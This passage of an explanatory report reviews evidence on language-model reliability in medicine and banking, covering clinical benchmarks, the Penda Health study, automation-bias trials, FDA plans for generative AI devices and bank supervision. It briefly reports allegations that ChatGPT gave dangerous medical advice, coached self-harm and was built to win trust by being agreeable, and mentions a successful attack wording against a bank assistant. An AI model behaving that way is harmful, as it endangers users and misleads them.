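Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four commercial clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for a doctor to spot than a wrong drug because nothing in the answer looks obviously strange. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

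A doctor who did nothing would have made a potentially severe error in 37% of the cases, more than any of the models did.

The percentages do not predict how many patients these systems would injure. The automated grader was strict and often counted a step as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The severity ratings came mostly from specialists with experience in university hospitals.

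The test is also too small to show that a model is very safe. It contains 1,100 items, but 1,000 are variants of the 100 original cases, and Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results from the same case. By the formula for correlated cases, the 1,100 items provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. A model that made no severe errors on the test could therefore still have a true severe error rate of around 2%.

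### Agents that work in patient records

*InclusionMed* also covers autonomous action. In one of its tests, PhysicianBench, an agent handles 100 cases in a simulated hospital record system. The agent must find information, take the right actions and document them, and it succeeds in a case only if it passes every checkpoint.

The ten highest-ranked models were each tested on 670 checkpoints. Together they failed 912 out of about 6,700, or roughly one in seven. The average case has 6.7 checkpoints, so if the failures were independent, only about 38% of cases would be free of errors. The models failed most often when they had to carry out an action, with a median failure rate of 17.4%. The rate for documentation was 14.6%, which is also a concern for record-keeping.

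Administrative work was harder still. CHI-Bench tests models on 75 cases from American healthcare administration, such as deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment in advance. The best models completed 25.3% of them in a single attempt. Agents with these failure rates need a person to check their work before it takes effect.

### The Penda Health study in Kenya

The largest of these studies of real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

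AI Consult sent the patient's record to GPT-4o each time the clinician finished a section. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow bell meant optional advice. A red warning opened a window that the clinician had to read before continuing, but the clinician still made every decision.

Independent physicians then looked for errors in the records. Korom and colleagues give the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. The last two columns show the approximate error rates implied by these two figures.

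| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error prevented | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The tool seems to have helped, although the reviewers still found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits where clinicians had the tool. They defined errors broadly, including failures such as not giving the patient a follow-up plan.

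It is less clear that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can link an AI tool to errors in a plan fairly easily, but that linking it to death or recovery is harder because many other things affect those outcomes. The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave.

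How Penda introduced the tool mattered a great deal. With an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in early tests it gave so many red warnings that clinicians might have begun to ignore them, so Penda raised the threshold for them. The benefit grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Over the study, the share of AI-group visits in which the first draft triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians were learning from the tool.

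Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so both organisations had an interest in a favourable result. Specialists might gain less than clinical officers from a similar tool.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

Other studies have found smaller benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises two earlier randomised trials with GPT-4. In the first, the model did well alone but did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. In the second, it modestly improved decisions about care.

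In April 2026 Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a much stronger model. Each of 101 American physicians handled six of the NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The physicians wrote better plans with access to AI, but still did worse than leading models working alone.

The transcripts help explain this. Some physicians never consulted the model, and those who did sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested. Combining the physicians' plans with all of GPT-5.4's recommendations would have produced a better plan than either one, so each included useful steps that the other lacked.

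The trial may exaggerate the physicians' disadvantage, because its scoring rewards long, complete plans and a busy doctor may leave out a step that seems obvious. It still shows that a hospital cannot use a model's score to predict how well its doctors will perform when they use the model.

### Wrong advice that doctors accept

People who work with automated systems often accept their recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them, a tendency called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

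*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial with a language model. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. These physicians chose the correct diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

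Those figures average over all six cases, so they understate the effect of faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians given faulty advice got about 62% of the other three right. That is more than half, but well below the 80% catch rate used in the earlier calculation of what a human reviewer adds.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice left people less accurate than they had been with no advice. The review also warns that explaining the advice does not consistently solve this problem and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

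These experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would accept in a real product, where doctors may find it harder to stay alert.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist, researchers checked whether doctors copied its assessments into their notes (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Software could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when an assessment was wrong.

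### Members of the public who ask about symptoms

Patients have less knowledge with which to judge an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Oxford, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

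The models did well when they received the whole scenario directly, but people who used them did not:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names one | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

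Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. The groups were about equally accurate in deciding where to seek care, and most people in each group chose wrongly.

The table shows that information was lost at two points. First, users did not always tell the model everything it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. A doctor would ask about the rest, because patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

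Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants kept a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations in which the model had named one.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

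Tests without human participants would not have revealed these problems. In some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of related exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the people who used it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Developers who test a health chatbot only on simulated patients may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

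The study took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking questions, though Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such improvements would help real users. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them less well. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that all six models it tested became markedly less accurate when simulated patients described their symptoms in a biased way.

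### The lawsuits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also argue OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win people's trust by being agreeable.

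OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users, that no system can be perfect, and that it would work with states on rules for the whole AI industry. In the statements Levy quotes, OpenAI does not address the claim about medical advice.

OpenAI also faces private claims. In one lawsuit, a Florida man says that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him and accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

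These are allegations, and even if courts accept them, they will not show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice. Even a low rate could harm many people. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, used a chatbot for health information at least once a month. If each of them asked one question a month and one answer in 100,000 caused serious harm, more than 400 people a month would be seriously harmed.

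### Errors with AI and errors without it

The case for these tools starts from the number of mistakes doctors already make. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Wu and colleagues also favour comparing a medical model with the care patients currently receive, since many have little access to specialists.

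The opposing argument is that a tool can prevent many ordinary errors and still cause a few terrible ones. Suppose a tool like Penda's prevents 5,500 diagnostic errors in 100,000 visits, and one in 1,000 of those errors would have been fatal. The tool would prevent five or six deaths. If it also caused a fatal error in one visit in 10,000, it would cause ten deaths, more than it prevented, despite greatly reducing the total number of errors.

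The Penda study could not rule this out. Its safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. But if clinicians had the tool in about half of the 39,849 visits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5 harmful events per 10,000 visits. This bound assumes that someone noticed and reported every harmful event.

An average improvement could hide worse care for psychiatric patients, or for people whose language and local diseases rarely appear in tests of the model, so a hospital should report errors separately for each group.

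Whether an imperfect tool does more good than harm depends partly on where it is used. A clinic whose patients wait months for a specialist has more to gain than a hospital with many specialists, but the clinic also has fewer people who could recognise the tool's mistakes.

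## How the FDA evaluates medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and US law treats some software as a device. When a hospital buys an authorised device, the FDA has already looked at evidence that it works. For any other AI tool, the hospital has to rely on the supplier's tests and its own.

### Which software is a medical device

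Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The same language model could therefore run inside both a regulated product and an unregulated one. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington research group, explains that the FDA does not usually regulate software for scheduling, billing or general wellness information. A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes is probably not regulated either, but adding a feature that generates diagnoses could change that.

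The law also excludes some software that advises health professionals. In its January 2026 guidance on this exclusion, the FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Language models make independent review harder because they can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

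| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Books appointments or prepares bills | Outside |
| Transcribes a visit | Outside, unless it also generates diagnoses |
| Gives general wellness tips | Outside |
| Suggests a treatment to a doctor and shows the evidence | May be outside, if the doctor can check the basis |
| Looks for pneumonia on a chest X-ray | Device |
| Tells a patient how to change an insulin dose | Device |

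The FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, MedTech Dive reports. People can therefore ask a chatbot about their health without the FDA having reviewed its answers, while a small company with a few hundred diabetic customers needs authorisation for a dosing tool. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work.

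### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Most others that need review go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can use the De Novo route.

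More than 96% of AI devices go through the FDA's 510(k) review, according to American Hospital Association comments in the trade magazine 24x7. In this review, the FDA compares a device with an existing product instead of setting an absolute limit on errors. Small declines in performance can therefore add up from one device to the next, as they can with repeated non-inferiority tests.

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI. But Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared a tool with a language model, made by UpDoc, in December 2025. Innolitics describes the tool as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the two accounts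 may differ over what counts as a generative AI device.

### Updating a device within agreed limits

A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally needs a new FDA review. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get permission for certain changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks the changes could create. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without another submission.

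Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults. Its plan might allow it to release a retrained version every three months, as long as each version finds at least 90% of 300 confirmed cases that it has not processed before. Using the software for children would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

The pass mark needs a margin for chance. A version that really finds only 88% of pneumonias would have about a one in six chance of reaching 90% on 300 cases. If the company made four such versions in a year and tested each on new cases, the chance of at least one passing would be about 51%. The FDA could reduce this risk by asking for more cases or a higher pass mark.

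The FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans suit a company that controls its own model, but a company that builds on someone else's foundation model cannot describe changes it does not know are coming.

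### The discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the agency's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper does not propose policy changes or set out what evidence makers will need. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

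The FDA may take a long time to issue formal policy on generative AI. Covington points out that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Until the FDA issues guidance on generative AI, makers have to work out with the agency what evidence each product needs.

According to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA thinks it may be unreasonable to test every input a generative device could receive, because such a device accepts almost any input and may answer the same one differently each time. Medical schools do not test students on every possible patient either, so the agency is considering a system modelled on how doctors qualify: exams, then supervised practice, then periodic checks.

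### Risk on two axes

How much evidence a device needs would depend on its risk, which the paper divides into two parts. One axis is what the software does:

- gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a heart-risk score
- directs someone to act, such as telling a patient to go to an emergency department
- acts under a clinician's supervision
- acts entirely on its own

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on adjusting basal insulin or on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk. Without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

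Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower the risk. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. Missing real emergencies would count as a fault, and so would sending every patient to an emergency department.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes with an established international standard for device risk, which considers how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A simple version of the calculation is

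expected harm per use = p × (1 − c) × s

where p is again the error rate, c the share of errors caught, and s the severity of the harm. The activity axis roughly represents c, because people have less chance to catch an error as software becomes more independent. The consequence axis represents s. Neither axis measures p, which has to come from testing, or the number of people who use the device.

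The table applies the axes to two invented tools. One summarises symptoms and the other changes a patient's basal insulin.

| Version of the tool | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises symptoms for a doctor | Gives information | Limited if the doctor asks again, severe if the summary omits chest pain and nobody notices | Whether it is a device at all |
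| Reads the symptoms and tells the patient to wait for an appointment | Directs action | Severe in an emergency | Exactly where information becomes direction |
| Recommends an insulin dose to a specialist | Directs action | Severe | How far the specialist's check lowers the risk |
| Recommends the dose to the patient | Directs action | Severe, and harder for the user to spot | How much extra evidence this requires |
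| Changes the dose in the patient's pump | Acts on its own | Severe | What evidence would be enough |

Suppose the insulin tool makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 recommendations. If a specialist catches 90% of these errors, 1 in 10,000 recommendations leads to a harmful dose. This rises to 8 in 10,000 if a patient catches only 20%, and to 10 in 10,000 if nobody checks. In this example, advice to a patient is nearly as dangerous as a tool that acts alone, although the two are far apart on the activity axis. This supports the FDA's suggestion that tools for patients may need to be rated as riskier.

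Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each position on the grid requires or which of the three existing device classes it corresponds to. A company could therefore agree with the FDA that its insulin tool is high risk and still not know whether it needs 300 test cases or 30,000.

### The competency assessment

Before release, a device would go through benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Both would test the finished product, including its instructions, data sources and safeguards, not just the foundation model.

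Benchmarking means testing the device at scale without patients. The paper has ten elements, and a maker would use those that fit its device:

| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended use, even under prompt injection; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations such as doses by weight; clear communication |
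| Generalisability | Steady results across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations; performance for different groups of patients |
| Agents only | Planning safely, noticing faulty tools, and stopping for a person before an irreversible step |

These elements cover most of the failures that researchers have found in medical models, including refusals of legitimate requests. The paper sets no passing scores, so a device's maker and the FDA could still disagree about whether the device was good enough after it had gone through every test.

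The graders, which could include language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data or become too easy, and it asks whether outside organisations could keep secret test sets. Innolitics favours a common exam, which would let reviewers compare scores across products. Makers might train for the exam, however, and a secret test set would reduce this risk only while it stayed secret.

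Clinical confirmation would then check the device in conditions closer to real care. The paper describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Run the device on past patients' records.
2. Run it alongside real care but hide its output from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the output came from.
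5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The FDA thinks some devices would not need a prospective study. But cheaper methods can miss important problems. Shadow deployment cannot show whether doctors would accept bad advice or ignore good advice, because they never see the device's advice. Actors playing patients would probably reveal more than simulated patients, though an actor who has studied a script may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would.

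When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is a low standard where errors are common, as in the Nairobi clinics. A device that only matched the median would also be worse than about half of all clinicians. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the agency also asks about comparing a device with what would happen without it, such as a long wait for a specialist.

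Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for familiar kinds of testing. She argues that the FDA should first explain how makers should specify what a generative device must do, because the pass marks depend on those specifications. For example, a maker must decide whether its symptom tool should ask about recent travel before it can tell whether leaving out the question is an error.

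### Confidential files on foundation models

A company that builds a device on another company's model may not know how the developer trained it or where it tends to fail. The FDA therefore asks about voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files". A developer such as Google or OpenAI would send the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could cite the file in their applications with the developer's permission.

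The FDA wants to know how the model was designed, where its training data came from, how it is known to fail in healthcare, how it performs for different groups of patients, and whether the developer promises to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the agency already uses a similar arrangement for drugs. A manufacturer of gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without revealing the recipe to the drug companies that buy them.

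A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials (2026)). The same model can behave very differently once a company adds its own instructions, document search and filters. An insulin tool that reads glucose levels in the wrong units could be dangerous even if the underlying model always does arithmetic correctly.

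Master files could give developers a reason to compete on reliability. If a file made applications quicker, device makers would prefer models that had one, especially if the developer also promised to announce updates. Innolitics expects that files could help developers stand out, but also quotes the FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices may bring in too little revenue to persuade a large developer to reveal how it trained its model, even in confidence.

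The files could also weaken competition. A developer with its own health products could refuse to let a rival device maker use its file, or charge for permission. Smaller developers might struggle to prepare a file. The FDA would learn more about quality from the files, but their contents would be confidential. Hospitals could not use them to compare models and would have to infer quality from which devices the agency authorised.

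### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on October 19, and the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented.

The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports using the two axes to plan tests and manage risk but does not want them to become a new system of device classes. It also asks for clear criteria and worked examples so that companies with similar tools do not place them differently.

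The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries on the grid could lead companies to design products with the boundaries in mind instead of the risks. For example, a company might reword "take four more units" as "patients like you often take four more units" to make its tool look less directive. The FDA plans to judge an output by what it does, whatever its wording, but this would help only if reviewers applied the approach consistently.

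The Chamber also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It argues that a tool that collects information for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is fair, but people using a chatbot in the Oxford study did far worse than the chatbot alone, which is a good reason to require that any tool that gives patients advice be tested with real users. Finally, the Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which could imply that software has a doctor's general ability.

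ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, called for manufacturers to be accountable for their devices and supported change control plans, according to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. The group also wants state and federal regulators to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision.

Patients' groups are more concerned about products that the FDA does not review. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Adjusting the two axes would not meet this request, because they apply only to devices.

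Clinicians and device makers had already disagreed about whether the existing rules are enough. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new review routes. When the FDA asked in an earlier consultation how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups thought manufacturers should do the monitoring (Healthcare Dive). Device companies asked the agency to use its existing rules.

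### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before release if its maker monitors it closely afterwards. The paper describes three ways to monitor a device: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watching for changes in patients, data or performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how to check those systems.

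Innolitics strongly supports relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company with nothing to sell yet. Monitoring continues as the patients and the model change. Innolitics would benefit from the policy because it builds testing software for device makers, but the sepsis model's uneven results across hospitals support its argument. A study at one or two sites could easily have missed those differences.

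Rare errors take a long time to find. Suppose a hospital uses a device 1,000 times a day, the device makes a harmful error once in 1,000 uses, and clinicians review 1% of its answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful error, they would need to review about 3,000 answers, which would take about 300 days. By then the device would have made about 300 harmful errors. Reviewing 10% of the answers would cut this to about 30 days and 30 errors, but clinicians would have to review 100 answers a day instead of 10.

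Reviewing 3,000 realistic cases before release would give the same chance of finding an error without putting any patients at risk. Monitoring after release is therefore a better substitute for testing when errors are frequent or do little harm, as with a tool that explains a diet sheet, than when they are rare and severe. Injury reports could reveal a dangerous fault sooner than random samples, but only if someone connects the injury to the device.

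Monitoring also has to lead to action. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after a device's release to settle some remaining questions about it, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well. A maker that monitors its own device also has a commercial reason not to search thoroughly for problems.

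Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes concentrating surveillance on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This would save effort on safer tools. But the targeted devices would include many whose dangerous errors take the longest to find by random sampling, so the samples would have to be large.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected makers can supply devices without the usual authorisation while they collect data on how patients do. The devices must be for clinician-supervised outpatient care under ACCESS, a new Medicare payment programme. They can treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety, but must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients.

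The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It asks candidates for evidence that their device is adequately safe, a plan to limit risks, and targets for patient outcomes. It expects the manufacturers to use their data to apply for ordinary authorisation later. In the meantime, it may agree not to enforce other rules, including some on informed consent and ethics board review.

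The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes the problem the pilot is meant to solve. Companies need results from real patients to get authorisation and payment, but hospitals and insurers are reluctant to use a product without those results.

In July 2026 the FDA chose Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, as the pilot's first participant, and three more companies had joined by August 21. One of them is Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, to Medicare patients by phone (Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). A caller with depression may mention suicide, and failing to recognise this would be severe on the discussion paper's consequence axis. Meeting the pilot's safety condition therefore depends heavily on how quickly a clinician would learn of such a call.

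FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. The data may not show whether they are unless the makers include a suitable comparison group. Many people with depression improve over a few months without any new treatment, so a maker that followed only patients who used its device could report good results even if the device did nothing.

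## Reliability in finance and how bank supervisors judge it

A bank can generally start using a language model without prior approval, whereas a medical device company usually needs the FDA's permission before it sells a new product. Bank supervisors send examiners afterwards to see how the bank controls its risks, and they can demand changes if its practices are unsafe. The main federal supervisors in the United States are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks. A bank therefore has to decide how reliable a model must be and defend that decision to an examiner.

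### What financial work requires

A bank must pay the exact amount of an invoice, whereas a doctor can work with a patient's approximate weight. A language model writes numbers as it writes words, one token at a time, so a wrong digit looks as natural as the right one. Misreading units causes larger errors. Company accounts often give figures in thousands of dollars, and a model that overlooks the note saying so will understate those figures by a factor of 1,000.

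Banks can avoid many of these errors by using the model to find the figures and ordinary software to do the arithmetic. Accounting programs also check that debits equal credits, but the totals still balance if the model sends the right amount to the wrong customer.

The size of an error matters as well as how often errors occur. If a_i is the amount of payment i, and e_i is 1 if the payment is wrong and 0 if it is right, the share of money that goes wrong is

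Σ a_i e_i / Σ a_i

Suppose an agent makes 990 payments of $100 and ten of $100,000, and gets one of the large ones wrong. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but 9.1% of the money has been misdirected.

Decisions about customers also have to be consistent and explainable. US lenders generally have to give a refused applicant specific reasons, and European law treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. A traditional scorecard takes off a fixed number of points for each missed payment, so the lender can show which items led to a refusal and repeat the calculation years later. A language model can also give a reason for a refusal, but that reason may have little to do with how it reached the answer. A lender can reduce this problem by using the language model only to read the applicant's documents and a scorecard to make the decision.

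If a bank cannot repeat a model's answer exactly, it can still keep an audit trail, a record of what happened at each step. For an agent, this would include the prompt, the documents it retrieved, the exact model version, every use of a tool, and the name of anyone who approved the result. If a bank discovers in June that its agent has been misreading foreign-currency statements since March, it can use good records to find and repay the affected customers, when it might otherwise have to recheck three months of work.

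Finally, payments and fraud checks have to continue when a supplier fails. If a bank had two suppliers, each available 99.9% of the time, and their outages were independent, both would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each supplier's outages came from a cloud company that both of them used, this would rise to about 53 minutes. The bank would also have to test its process with each model, since the second may make different mistakes.

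### When many firms use the same model

A model failure at one bank mostly affects that bank and its customers, but if many banks depend on the same model, they may all have the same problem on the same day.

If 20 banks each have a 1% chance per year of a serious model failure, and the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks have one in a given year is about 1 in 730,000. If all 20 use one model that fails everywhere at once, the chance is 1 in 100. In both cases the 20 banks together average one failure every five years, so no single bank would notice a difference in its own risk.

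An outage is the simplest way for banks that share a model to fail together, but a faulty update or an attack could also cause this. Blue41 found wording that worked on bunq's assistant, and a criminal who did the same at one bank could try the wording on every other bank that used the same model. Markets face the further danger that models at many investment funds could interpret a central bank's statement in the same way and sell the same bonds within seconds. The price may then fall much further than any of the funds expected.

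Real banks would be less likely to all fail at once than the banks in this example, because each adds its own instructions, limits and staff. Still, individual banks have little reason to reduce the shared risk. If the most popular model has a 1% chance of failing and a less popular one has a 2% chance, a bank that switches to the less popular model doubles its own risk to make the whole system slightly safer. Only a supervisor that can see which models all the banks use is well placed to deal with this.

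### Tests on financial documents and tasks

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the kind of research financial analysts do. Experts wrote 537 questions about American companies, ranging from finding a single figure to building a financial model. The agents could search the web and the public database of company filings. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $3.79 per question.

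o3 is now well out of date. Anthropic reported a score of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the current models probably do better still. How much the remaining errors matter depends on what happens next. An analyst can compare an answer with the filing before anyone trades on it, so even a 40% error rate might be tolerable in a research assistant. It would be absurd in an agent that pays suppliers.

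*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested the repeatability of five models on financial tasks such as answering questions from company filings and writing database queries. It ran each task 16 times under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical output every time, while a much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent only 12.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide (3.5% to 36%) because there were only 16 runs, but the gap between the models is too large to be due to chance. Database queries varied less than written answers.

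The paper favours small models for regulated work, which makes sense if a bank has to reproduce a report exactly. The bank would still have to check accuracy separately.

Neither study measured how often an agent moves money wrongly. The closest evidence is still the wrong charges and refunds in the Princeton airline tests.

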